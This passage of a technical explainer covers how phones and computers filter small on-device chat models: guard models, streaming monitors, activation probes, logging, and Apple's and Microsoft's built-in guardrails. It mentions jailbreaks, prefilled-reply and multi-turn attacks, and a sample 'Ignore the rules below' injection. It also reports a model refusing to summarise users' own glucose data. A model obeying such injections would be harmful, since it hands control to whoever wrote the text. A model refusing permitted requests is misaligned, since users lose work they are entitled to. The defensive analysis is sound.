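where *r* is the width of the narrow tables and *α* sets the strength of the change. Elesedy and colleagues chose *r* = 32 and *α* = 64. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights, while its two narrow tables have 131,072 between them. On Llama 3.2 1B, the guard added about three million parameters in total, or 6 megabytes at 16 bits.

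To check a text, the app switches the adapter on and reads the new output layer, which gives one score for overall harm and one for each of 14 categories. To chat, it switches the adapter off and uses the original output layer, so the chat model behaves exactly as before, unlike a model retrained to refuse more.

The method saves memory but not much time. The adapter changes the output of every layer, so the phone can't reuse the chat model's computation and has to run the text through the whole model again. With a three-billion-parameter chat model, this second run takes more than four times as much computation per token as the pruned Llama Guard. The next section covers activation probes, which avoid the second run by reading the outputs the chat model has already computed.

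Elesedy and colleagues tested LoRA-Guard on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people had labelled for harm. With Llama 3.2 1B, LoRA-Guard had a recall of 85%, a false positive rate of 16% and an F1 of 0.87. The uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B had a recall of 49%, a false positive rate of 3% and an F1 of 0.65. The comparison favours LoRA-Guard because it was trained on other examples from the same collection.

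The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar data. LoRA-Guard had a considerably higher false positive rate than the Llama Guard models on a set of prompts from OpenAI. The researchers suspect that BeaverTails has a low threshold for labeling content unsafe. All the guards did poorly on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations from a public chatbot demo.

Sharing weights also ties the guard to one chat model, so the adapter needs retraining if the developer replaces that model. The researchers used 16-bit computation, so a developer who ships a 4-bit model would have to test the adapter on that build. If someone has sabotaged the chat model, the guard runs on the same sabotaged weights.

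### Small guards of 2025 and 2026

More recent guard models perform better at similar sizes, and some cover many more languages. The memory figures below are for the weights alone at 4 bits each, but the scores are for the models as published, so a developer would need to repeat the tests after compressing a model.

| Guard | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Languages | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
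| SupraSafety-18M | 18 million | 9 MB | English | 0.86, own validation set |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 150 MB | English tests | 0.88, five English sets |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, smallest | 0.6 billion | 300 MB | 119 | 0.87–0.88, same five sets |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | 2 GB | 12 | 0.85, three English sets |

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the speed of an encoder with the detail of a written verdict. Its input lists the possible labels, each with its own marker, before the text to be checked. The model processes this input once and turns the numbers at each marker into a score for that label. GLiGuard can therefore judge in a single pass whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves and which of 11 jailbreak techniques it uses. Its average F1 was 0.877 on prompts and 0.827 on responses, compared with 0.894 and 0.841 for the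 best of the much larger guards tested.

The extra labels can improve recall but also create false alarms. Rejecting any prompt that received a harm category, even if the main verdict was "safe", raised F1 from 0.934 to 0.977 on one set of plainly harmful prompts but lowered it from 0.730 to 0.690 on OpenAI's more ambiguous prompts.

Some encoders score lower. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a paper on a related family of models, reports an F1 of 0.802 on prompts from the Aegis 2.0 test set, where GLiGuard reached 0.852. It also found that larger guards still performed better on responses and in languages other than English.

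Generating text takes up much of a guard model's running time on a fast chip. On a data-centre processor with a 64-token input, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds, while the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard took 421 and 426, so doubling the size made almost no difference. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 milliseconds because it generates a single word. A phone processes input more slowly than a data-centre chip, so the ratios would differ, but each extra word of output would still add to the delay.

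Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, which takes longer still. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guards on the same data with and without reasoning and found that reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Na's encoder, LeanGuard, matched a reasoning guard built on a much larger model. It also kept far more recall when very few false positives were allowed, the setting that matters most on a phone. Na cautions that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

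*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a two-billion-parameter guard for AI agents that operate a phone's apps. Before each action, the guard reads the screen, updates its notes on what the user has authorised, and writes a verdict. In a test on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone chip, the guard was quantised to 4 bits and had a median delay of 4.7 seconds. A guard that reads and writes this much is therefore still slow on a good phone, though checking a chat prompt is an easier job.

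Among guards that output only a short verdict, the smallest Qwen3Guard model is a strong candidate for phones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that sort text into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Each app can choose whether to block controversial text. A separate version classifies an answer while the chat model is still writing it.

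The smallest model's reported average F1 is 0.881 on seven sets of English prompts, but this figure uses the better of the strict and loose settings for each set. A developer has to choose one setting before knowing what users will ask. With either setting fixed, the average is about 0.85. The eight-billion-parameter version averages about 0.86 by the same calculation, so the smallest model scores only slightly lower. On the five prompt sets that both models were tested on, the smallest model averages 0.874 (strict) and 0.876 (loose), nearly the same as GLiGuard's 0.877.

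The Chinese guard YuFeng-XGuard also has a version with 0.6 billion parameters. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that this version had an average F1 of 0.836 across more than ten languages, compared with 0.826 for the smallest Qwen3Guard in its loose setting and 0.799 in its strict one. The much larger WildGuard scored 0.801.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety accepts pictures as well as text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did slightly worse than Qwen3Guard on English text, with an F1 of 0.85 against 0.89 on prompts and 0.83 against 0.86 on responses. Across several languages, it matched Qwen3Guard on prompts and beat it on responses, with 0.847 against 0.817. The paper describes the model as small enough for local use, but at 4 bits its weights alone would take up about 2 gigabytes, more than those of a three-billion-parameter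 chat model, so it is better suited to a laptop than to most phones.

### A policy in the weights or in the prompt

LiteLMGuard's policy exists only in its weights. To allow questions about lock-picking as a hobby, someone has to write and label new examples, retrain the classifier and send every phone a new copy. Other guards can take a policy as input at run time. *Llama Guard* (2023) adapted its model to new policies by describing unfamiliar categories in the prompt, sometimes with a few examples.

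Nemotron 3.5 accepts a policy in ordinary language. The developer of a cooking app could tell it to allow questions about knives but reject medical advice, and could change that policy by editing a sentence. On two test sets with supplied policies, Singh and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the best competing model. Having Nemotron write out its reasoning made it slower and left the average at 0.85.

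GLiGuard takes its labels as part of the input, so a developer can leave out the ones an app doesn't need. However, Zaratiana and colleagues tested it on tasks it had been trained on and left wider tests of other label sets to future work, so a developer can't assume that the model will apply a new label correctly.

A supplied policy slows a guard down on a phone, because the guard has to process the policy as well as the prompt. With a 500-token policy and a 50-token prompt, it processes eleven times as many tokens as it would for the prompt alone. Standard instructions similarly slow some guards with fixed policies. Qwen3Guard's instructions, for example, list its categories and explain the task.

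If a guard processes text from left to right and the policy always comes first, the phone can avoid most of the repetition by processing the policy once and reusing the stored results for each new prompt. For a model with the dimensions of Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, the stored results for 500 tokens take up about 12 megabytes at 16 bits per value. The phone has to process the policy again whenever it changes or the app clears the stored results.

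A phone running an encoder such as GLiGuard has to process the labels again for every prompt, because the encoder reads in both directions and the numbers it computes for each label depend on the prompt that follows. Long policies may not fit, since SupraSafety-18M and LeanGuard accept at most 512 tokens of input.

Zhang and colleagues moved a long policy from the prompt into the weights of a small guard model. They gave a large cloud model detailed rules and examples for each app and collected its verdicts and explanations. They then trained the guard to reproduce these from a much shorter prompt without the app-specific rules. The phone doesn't have to process those rules at every step, but changing them requires retraining the guard.

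## How can a device monitor a model's behaviour while it runs?

Local behavioural monitoring means checking, on the device, what a model does while it runs. The developer can have the monitor examine the finished answer, each token as it appears, the numbers the model computes internally, or how the conversation develops.

### Checking the finished answer

If a model on a phone generates ten tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 30 seconds. An app that hides the answer until an output filter has checked it leaves the user with an empty screen for those 30 seconds. Few people would tolerate this, so developers look for ways to check an answer as the model generates it.

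A device can run an ordinary guard model repeatedly on the text generated so far. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test that does this every 32 tokens. For a 512-token answer, the guard runs 16 times and processes 4,352 tokens in total, 8.5 times the length of the answer.

A guard trained on complete answers is also less accurate on partial ones. "To open a lock without a key, you first need" could lead to a locksmith's phone number or instructions for burglary. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guards on partial answers that grew sentence by sentence. On their own test set, which includes the model's written reasoning, WildGuard wrongly flagged 45% of harmless answers at some point, although its F1 on the complete answers was 0.954.

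### Stopping an answer partway through

A streaming guard classifies every token as it arrives. Qwen3Guard's streaming version stores its results for earlier tokens so it doesn't have to process them again, and a small output layer classifies each new token using the guard's internal representation of it.

To train this version, the developers needed to know where in an answer the harm starts, but most safety data sets label only whole answers. The developers therefore cut harmful answers off at each token and had several models continue the text. They labelled a token unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations broke the policy and a large model also classified the text up to that token as unsafe.

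In nearly 86% of 813 test answers, the guard raised its first flag in the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one. Harm was harder to detect when the text included written reasoning, and the guard detected it within 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases. That many tokens is roughly a hundred English words, enough for a short set of instructions.

Judging fragments reduces accuracy somewhat. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the streaming version had an average F1 of 0.792 on English responses, compared with 0.820 for the ordinary version. Across English and several other languages, the averages were 0.706 for the streaming version and 0.742 for the ordinary one.

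A monitor can also flag an answer too early. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. The eight-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard tended to stop before that token, apparently because it reacted to single keywords. The 86% figure doesn't fully reflect this problem, because a flag at the start of the marked sentence counts as a hit even if the harmful words come at the end.

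A streaming guard can learn to judge the prompt and ignore the answer, in which case it will stop a refusal of a harmful request as readily as harmful instructions. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. A guard trained on ordinary data classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. In that data, 97.8% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt.

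The researchers corrected this by training on 106,043 additional answers, which included a harmful answer to the same prompt for every safe one. About half of the harmful answers began harmlessly. After this training, false positives on six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912. That is still about 14% of the harmless answers, but sensitive subjects come up far more often in these sets than in ordinary phone use.

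The resulting guard has 0.8 billion parameters, or about 400 megabytes of weights at 4 bits. Lenin and colleagues report a time of 0.37 milliseconds per token on an H100, a data-centre chip, averaged over 64 answers checked at once. With a single answer, as on a phone, each token took 22 milliseconds. Much of that was software overhead, so neither figure predicts the delay on a phone. By parameter count, the guard would add about a quarter to the computation of a three-billion-parameter chat model.

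### How false alarms add up

A streaming guard has hundreds of chances to make a mistake in each answer. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and the app stops at the first flag. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless 500-token answers that it stops is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.39

or 39%. To stop only 1% of them, the guard could wrongly flag no more than one token in 50,000.

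In practice, errors tend to cluster. For example, the innocent phrase "kill the lights" might raise the score for several tokens in a row. If half of all false flags are immediately followed by another, the same 0.1% of tokens are flagged in fewer, longer runs, and about 22% of harmless answers contain at least one flag.

The app can reduce false alarms by reporting harm only after two flagged tokens in a row, as Qwen3Guard's streaming version does. If errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 39% to about 0.05%. With the clustered errors above, it would cut the rate only from 22% to 12%, so a developer has to measure the benefit on real text.

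Another option is a running average of the scores. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the guard's score for token *t*, the app can compute

*s<sub>t</sub>* = 0.9 *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 0.1 *p<sub>t</sub>*

and stop the answer when *s<sub>t</sub>* passes 0.5. A single score of 1 raises the average from 0 to only 0.1. If the scores stay at 0.9, the average passes 0.5 after eight tokens.

Eight tokens matter little in a long set of instructions, but a harmful answer can be a single word, such as "yes" to a question about mixing two chemicals. Lenin and colleagues' English guard therefore stops an answer after one token scoring at least 0.975, or two in a row scoring at least 0.70. Their multilingual guard needs three high scores in a row, so it can't catch an answer of one or two tokens.

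The app can also check less often. Yu and colleagues check once per sentence, which reduces 500 checks to perhaps 25. Their system holds each sentence back until the guard has approved it, while the chat model writes the next one. On average over five test sets, the system caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones at some point. The eight-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard caught about 70% within two sentences and wrongly flagged 9.3%.

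The researchers count the two sentences from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins, so a guard that judges only the prompt would look very fast. Their guard has about four billion parameters, which is more than most phones could hold alongside a chat model. On a phone, both models would share a processor and memory, so checking one sentence would slow the writing of the next.

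### Reading the model's internal numbers

At each layer, the chat model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with a logistic function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(**w**·**h** + *b*)</sup>)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant that shifts the score. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8 and a constant of −1. The sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a score of 0.65.

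To train the probe, a developer runs the chat model on labelled examples, saves the activations, and adjusts **w** and *b* until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. This training does not change the chat model.

A probe on a layer 3,000 numbers wide needs about 3,000 multiplications per token, about a millionth of what a chat model with three billion parameters needs. The probe's weights take up about 6 kilobytes at 16 bits. Even a probe on every layer would add almost nothing to memory or battery use.

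Many published probes are larger than this but still much smaller than a guard model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes 12.6-million-parameter probes that read the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They reached an F1 of 0.99 on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, but 0.83 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on Aegis 2.0. The last two scores are close to those of good guard models, although the probes have less than 0.2% as many parameters as the chat model.

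Probes are well suited to detecting attacks in which somebody writes the first few tokens of a compliant reply. Such attacks weakened refusals in Kaya's experiments, and an input filter that reads only the user's prompt can't detect them. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations during the first few tokens the model then generates. In tests on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, ranged from 0.968 to 1.000. Guessing would give 0.5. However, the attacks used standard openings, and a determined attacker could write others.

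The best layer to read can vary from token to token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with about 16 million parameters that chooses several layers for each token and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. Its training penalises scores that fall from one token to the next, which discourages brief spikes. The paper reports that this design matched or beat leading guards, but it used a separately trained monitor for each combination of chat model and data set, so the results are weak evidence of how one monitor would handle unfamiliar requests.

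Most of this evidence comes from models with at least seven billion parameters, so it may not apply to the smaller models that phones usually run. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that a probe tested while the chat model wrote its own answers did substantially better with a stronger chat model.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, cites earlier work in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 had not necessarily identified the malicious content. In another case, acting on a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an agent succeed less often. A developer therefore has to choose a threshold, count alarms per answer and test what happens after the app acts on an alarm.

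A cascade can make the false alarms less disruptive. *PGuard* (2026) describes a probe-like monitor that scores all traffic as the model generates it and passes only flagged content to a larger guard. On a phone, a false alarm from the probe would then delay the answer by a few seconds instead of wrongly blocking it. The larger guard never sees harmful answers that the probe misses, so the probe needs a low threshold for flagging. In the paper's design, an app can also report scores only once every few tokens to save work.

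Like LoRA-Guard's adapter, a probe is tied to one chat model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that activation monitors depend on the internal geometry of one checkpoint (one saved version of a model's weights). It is therefore safest to train and test the probe on the compressed build.

### Following the conversation

Token checks and probes usually check one answer at a time, so they can miss an attack that builds over several turns, such as Crescendo. A guard could process the whole conversation instead, but twenty turns of 200 tokens come to 4,000 tokens, and some of the small guards described earlier accept at most 512.

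A monitor that needs less computation could score each turn and add up the scores. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, provide some evidence that this would help. They analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from 3,278 conversations with 19 people whom chatbot use had harmed. The best predictor of an undesirable next message was the share of undesirable content so far, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (1 means no effect). The odds ratio was 2.7 for an undesirable user message immediately before. The length of the conversation made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.04.

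If this pattern holds more widely, an app should become more cautious after several borderline turns, not just because a conversation is long. But 19 people who came to harm are not typical users, and the monitor would still need a classifier to label each turn.

### A formula for when good answers turn bad

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, developed a formula intended to predict when a model running offline will switch from good answers to bad ones. They described it in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, October 2026).

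The method starts with six phrases for the good answer, such as "The Earth is round", and six for the bad one, such as "The Earth is flat". The model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and the averages of these lists are **B** for the good answer and **D** for the bad one. The overlap between two lists is their dot product: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. For a conversation made up of pieces **P**<sub>1</sub>, **P**<sub>2</sub> and so on, the number of good pieces of text before the switch is

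*N* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (**P**<sub>*i*</sub>·**B** − **P**<sub>*i*</sub>·**D**) exp(**P**<sub>*i*</sub>·**B**/*T*) / [(**B**·**D** − **B**·**B**) exp(**B**·**B**/*T*)]

rounded up to a whole number, where *T* is a scaling constant. If the user's question overlaps more with the bad answer than with the good one, the model gives the bad answer at once. If it overlaps more with the good answer, the model starts well. It then stays good if **B** overlaps more with itself than with **D**. Otherwise each good piece of text pulls the model towards the bad answer until it switches.

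Johnson and Huo illustrate this with lists of two numbers. The question is (0.4, −0.3), **B** is (0.8, 0) and **D** is (0.9, 0.5). The question's overlap is 0.32 with **B** and 0.21 with **D**, so the first answer is good. But **B** has an overlap of 0.72 with **D** and only 0.64 with itself, so the output will later switch to **D**. Suppose the user asks the question, makes two remarks and asks again. With *T* = 1, two remarks at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards **D**, give *N* = 1, while two at (−0.2, −0.2) give *N* = 4. The user's earlier remarks can therefore hasten or delay the switch.

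The test for whether the switch is immediate is closely related to an activation probe. It multiplies the conversation's average activations by **D** − **B** and checks whether the result is positive. The weights come from twelve phrases instead of thousands of labelled examples, so the monitor takes very little work to build and very little compute to run.

Johnson and Huo used seven open-weight models, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, to test a formula that predicts when AI chatbots will go rogue. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted an immediate or a delayed switch in 19 of the 21 cases, the figure given in Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 of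 19, which leaves out two borderline cases.

Most of the switches were immediate, which makes this less impressive. In the earlier test on six of the models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13. A three-case advantage on three questions is too small to rely on.

The formula can't handle negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so the two have similar activations. In two of the 18 cases, the activations pointed to the bad answer although the model had written a harmless sentence containing "not". A safety monitor will often encounter such sentences, since good advice includes many phrases like "do not mix these". Nautilus also reports that the formula works less well when several answers compete.

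In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, objects that the models tested were old and basic and that the simplified theory can't represent safety training. Johnson replies that these models have the same underlying design as the most advanced ones and that some of them were fairly large. The shared design makes the idea worth testing on current models, but Xing's objection about safety training matters for phones because their chat models have usually been trained to refuse harmful requests. For now, there is much better evidence for using an ordinary probe trained on varied examples.

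### Putting the checks together

SafeShield, the system by Zhou and colleagues, shows how several monitors can work around one small model, in this case Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers invented no new detector. They used existing tools for the system's four decisions and specified how each one affects the next:

| Decision | How SafeShield makes it |
|---|---|
| Admit the request? | Pattern rules and a jailbreak classifier |
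| How to handle it? | A language model compares it with stored examples of what users may want |
| Enough evidence? | A search of local documents, with a minimum match score |
| Release the answer? | Checks for harmful text, stability and agreement with the documents |

The stability check generates several versions of the answer and measures how similar they are, since a model that makes up a fact often makes up a different one each time. In a test on 400 answers, 64 of which contained invented facts, the check reached an AUROC of 0.723 using five samples per answer. On a phone, generating that many samples would be slow and use a lot of power for a fairly weak signal.

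On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful prompts, the model alone gave unsafe responses to 63 (15.75%). With SafeShield, it gave an unsafe response to only one (0.25%). Removing only the input check raised the rate to 6.75%, while removing only the output check did not change it. The input check rejects most of these prompts, so few unsafe responses were left for the output check to catch. Innocent prompts that lead to harmful answers would be a fairer test of the output check.

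The better protection came with more false alarms. On a separate set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SafeShield blocked 88% of the harmful ones, compared with 69% for the bare model. It also blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.5%.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the decisions have to control one another. They kept the input check and its records but let rejected requests continue to the model. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, while the share of harmless requests it refused barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.5%. The detector was equally good in both versions, but its rejections had no effect in the weaker one.

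The researchers also built a broader test of 600 scenarios, some of them reworded to hide the user's intent:

| Scenario | Handled correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or adversarial request | 195 of 240 | 81% |
| Safety of the output | 84 of 120 | 70% |
| Invented facts | 102 of 105 | 97% |
| Use of retrieved documents | 75 of 90 | 83% |
| Harmless request | 42 of 45 | 93% |
| All | 498 of 600 | 83% |

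The 81% result is a better guide to performance against real attacks than the near-perfect HarmBench result, because attackers reword their requests. Output safety was the weakest area, with failures that included pseudoscientific claims and comparisons between protected groups. Detecting these requires a judgement about values as well as a search for dangerous instructions.

Zhou and colleagues report delays but don't name the hardware, so their figures can't show whether SafeShield would be fast enough on a phone. Four billion parameters at 4 bits each take up about 2 gigabytes, not counting the classifier, stored examples and documents.

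### What a local log is worth

SafeShield logs every decision. Each entry records which of the four decisions the system made, the rule or threshold it applied, the evidence it used, the outcome and the time. The log includes approvals as well as rejections, so a developer who investigates a harmful answer can find the stage that should have stopped it. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether human auditors could use the log.

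A company that hosts its models can employ people to read such logs, but on a phone the log might go unread until someone deletes the app. An unread log protects nobody, like the rejections that SafeShield recorded but did not enforce. The log would need little storage. At 200 bytes per decision, four decisions per request and 100 requests a day, a year of entries would take up about 29 megabytes.

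Software on the phone can still use a log that no person reads. For example, the app could become stricter for the rest of a conversation after three rejections within ten requests, which would partly make up for SafeShield's lack of memory across turns. The threshold has to allow for false alarms. If the input check wrongly rejects 10% of harmless requests, independently of one another, about 7% of harmless users would get at least three rejections in their first ten requests.

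A log also creates a privacy risk if it contains the user's full prompt, as the example entries in SafeShield do. People often choose an offline model for questions about their health or a legal problem, and anyone who unlocks the phone could find those questions in the log. An app can store only the rule, the score and the time, and delete old entries after a few weeks. But without the prompt, a developer who receives a complaint can see which rule blocked the request but not whether the request should have been blocked. The app could ask the user to attach the prompt to the complaint, so that nothing leaves the device unless the user chooses to send it.

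## How do phone and computer makers filter their built-in models?

An app that uses the operating system's own model also gets its filter. The operating system's maker trains that filter and decides how it changes, while the app sends in text and receives either an answer or an error. Apple lets an app turn the filter off for some text tasks but not adjust it by category. Microsoft lets an app adjust the filter by category, but according to its documentation, no setting may be looser than the default.

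### Apple's checks around a request

Apps on iPhones, iPads and Macs use Apple's on-device model through the Foundation Models framework. Apple (2025) describes guardrail models, separate from the chat model, that intercept harmful prompts. The framework applies its guardrails before the model runs and again after it produces an answer.

Apple counts instructions, prompts and tool calls as input. Instructions are the developer's standing directions to the model, such as "help people write diary entries by asking about their day". Prompts are the individual requests that follow. Tool calls are the model's requests to functions in the app, such as a recipe search. The output check is partly meant to catch harmful answers to prompts worded to get past the input check. Apple doesn't say in its talk whether the input check also covers the text a tool sends back, which matters if the tool fetches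 web pages that anyone could have written.

Apple also trained the model to obey instructions over prompts, so the company warns developers never to put a user's text in the instructions. If a diary app inserted the user's nickname there, someone could enter "Ignore the rules below" as a nickname. The model would treat those words as coming from the developer and give them more weight than if they appeared in the prompt.

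### What the app learns from a block

When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives a guardrail violation error. A log in *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, contains only the explanation "May contain sensitive or unsafe content". It doesn't identify the category of harm or the words responsible, so the developer has to find the cause by trial and error. Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team suggests removing words that might be sensitive, or adding detail to a short prompt.

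Guardrail violations, refusals by the model itself and unsupported languages each produce a different error. When Firefox summarises text, for example, its code on Searchfox labels a guardrail violation "safety blocked" and gives unsupported languages their own label, but it groups refusals with missing model files under "unknown". A developer who wants to know how often safety measures stop a feature needs to count refusals as well as guardrail violations.

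The app also has to decide what to show the user. Apple suggests ignoring the error if the feature started on its own, such as an automatic summary. If the user is waiting for a response they requested, Apple suggests explaining that the app can't process the request or offering an alternative. Apple's image generator, Image Playground, lets people undo the prompt that caused the error.

### The permissive mode

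Some harmless tasks require giving the model violent or otherwise sensitive text. For example, a news app might ask the model to summarise an article about a murder trial. The guardrails may block the request, even though the summary would tell the reader nothing that the article doesn't.

For such tasks, Apple offers a permissive mode that developers select in code when they create the model. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, the person who wrote Apple's guide to safer output recommends this mode for summarising news and says it turns the guardrails off. The model may still refuse some requests in this mode.

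The permissive mode makes sense when the user already has the text and the model only shortens or rephrases it. But rewriting can make a text more dangerous. If someone pasted in rough notes about a burglary and asked for a clear checklist, the checklist would be more useful to a burglar than the notes. The mode is therefore safer behind a "Summarise" button with a fixed prompt than in an open chat box.

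The permissive mode also works only for plain text. If the app asks for output that follows a schema, the framework applies the default guardrails. A post on the Apple Developer Forums describes how the developer of the sports app mentioned earlier ran into this limit on the iOS 27 beta. The prompt "Tell me about Judd Trump", about a professional snooker player, failed in the default mode. In the permissive mode, it worked when the app asked for ordinary text but failed when the app asked for a player card with fields for name and nationality.

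The remedy discussed earlier, having the model return only the player's number, would help only if the output check caused the block. The user's question also contains the name, so the input check may have reacted to it instead, and the error doesn't show which check was responsible. The app could also request plain text in a simple layout and extract the fields itself, but the model might not follow the layout.

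### Language and region

The same prompt can pass on one phone and fail on another because the language and region settings affect Apple's guardrails. The Apple employee in the forum thread therefore asks developers who report a false alarm to include their Siri language setting, such as "Spanish (Mexico)".

By 2025, Apple had added language-specific training data to its guardrail models while keeping one multilingual adapter. In its June 2026 overview, Apple refers to "language-specific guardrail models". It also refers to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and says native speakers refine the tests for each region. Apple also consulted legal and cultural experts when it expanded to new languages, so some differences between regions are probably intentional.

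A developer who tests only in American English can't assume the results apply elsewhere. According to Apple's developer documentation page *SystemLanguageModel*, the model's availability depends on both the device and the region, so in some regions there is no model to test. The app then needs an alternative, and if that is another language model, it may not have Apple's guardrails.

### What iOS 27 changed

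Apple changed both the filter and the model behind it in iOS 27. In Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a talk from the beta period, engineers say they adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and were making further improvements for iOS 27. They give no error rates for either version, so developers can't tell from the talk how much the filter improved or whether the changes reduced recall.

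Apple now has two on-device models. One has three billion parameters, like its predecessor. The other has 20 billion and runs only on Apple's most capable devices. It keeps most of its parameters in the phone's storage and uses one to four billion at a time. Apps can also include pictures in their prompts, so a harmful request could arrive as a photo of a handwritten note. The talk doesn't explain how the guardrails check pictures.

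A new model can refuse requests that the old one answered, even if the filter becomes more lenient. A health app developer reports in *Foundation Models*, a forum post about the second iOS 27 beta, that the model refused every request to summarise a user's own glucose and menstrual cycle data. The same prompts had worked on iOS 26. The permissive mode didn't help because the refusals came from the model, not the guardrails. Developers have no similar setting to relax the model's own refusals, though Apple may have fixed the problem before release.

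Apple's documentation lists three model versions, for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, iOS 26.4 and iOS 27.0. An app may run on all three, since people update their phones at different times. The list doesn't include versions of the guardrails. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer describes requests that began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5, but the list shows no new model version for that release. One report can't establish the cause, but a version number for the guardrails would have helped the developer look for it.

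### Microsoft's severity levels

Microsoft's Phi Silica comes with a filter that grades text by severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A text can belong to more than one category. The filter checks both prompts and responses by default. Developers can set the maximum severity allowed in each category, separately for prompts and responses.

These separate settings suit an app for people in distress. Its developer could keep the default filter level for what users write about self-harm but allow only the mildest self-harm content in responses. Apple's single permissive mode doesn't allow this.

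The default setting is "medium". Developers can choose a stricter setting, "low", which returns only content at severity levels 0 and 1, but Microsoft lists a looser setting, "high", as unavailable.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about these settings. It describes "medium" as returning levels 0 to 3 but also as blocking level 3 and above. The sample code sets sexual content in prompts to "high", which is unavailable, and violence to "minimum", which the text doesn't explain. Developers who rely on a particular threshold should test it with real examples.

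None of the four categories clearly covers burglary, credit card fraud or phishing, all of which appeared in the phone tests described at the start. For those requests, an app has to rely on Phi Silica's own refusals or add a check. Microsoft mentions a default blocklist alongside its on-device classifiers in its guidance on responsible development for Windows, but a list of fixed terms has the weaknesses described earlier.

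Microsoft modelled the Windows filter on its cloud service, Azure AI Content Safety. It uses the same four categories for models in its cloud, where neural classifiers grade the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high. A company that uses both filters can describe its policy in the same terms, but the two may grade the same sentence differently.

### The two filters compared

| | Apple's Foundation Models framework | Microsoft's Phi Silica |
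|---|---|---|
| Where does the filter run? | On the device, before and after the model | On the device, before and after the model |
| Can an app relax it? | Yes, for plain text, by choosing the permissive mode | Not beyond the default, according to the documentation |
| Can an app tighten it? | By adding its own checks | Yes, by category, separately for prompts and responses |
| Does the developer learn the reason for a block? | Only that content may be sensitive or unsafe | Not covered in the moderation guide |
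| How does it change? | Apple has announced guardrail changes with iOS releases | Not covered in the moderation guide |

Neither Apple's 2026 overview nor Microsoft's moderation guide gives the filter's size, recall or false positive rate. Apple's overview also mentions a safety taxonomy, its list of sensitive subjects, but doesn't name the categories. Developers can compare the documented settings, but they have to run both filters on the same prompts to find out which one catches more.

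Google's Gemini Nano runs in Chrome and on Android phones, where apps use it through a system service called AICore. The Chromium rule format described earlier shows what a rule for the model in Chrome can do, but not which rules a given feature uses or whether a website can relax them.

### The platform's floor and the app's duties

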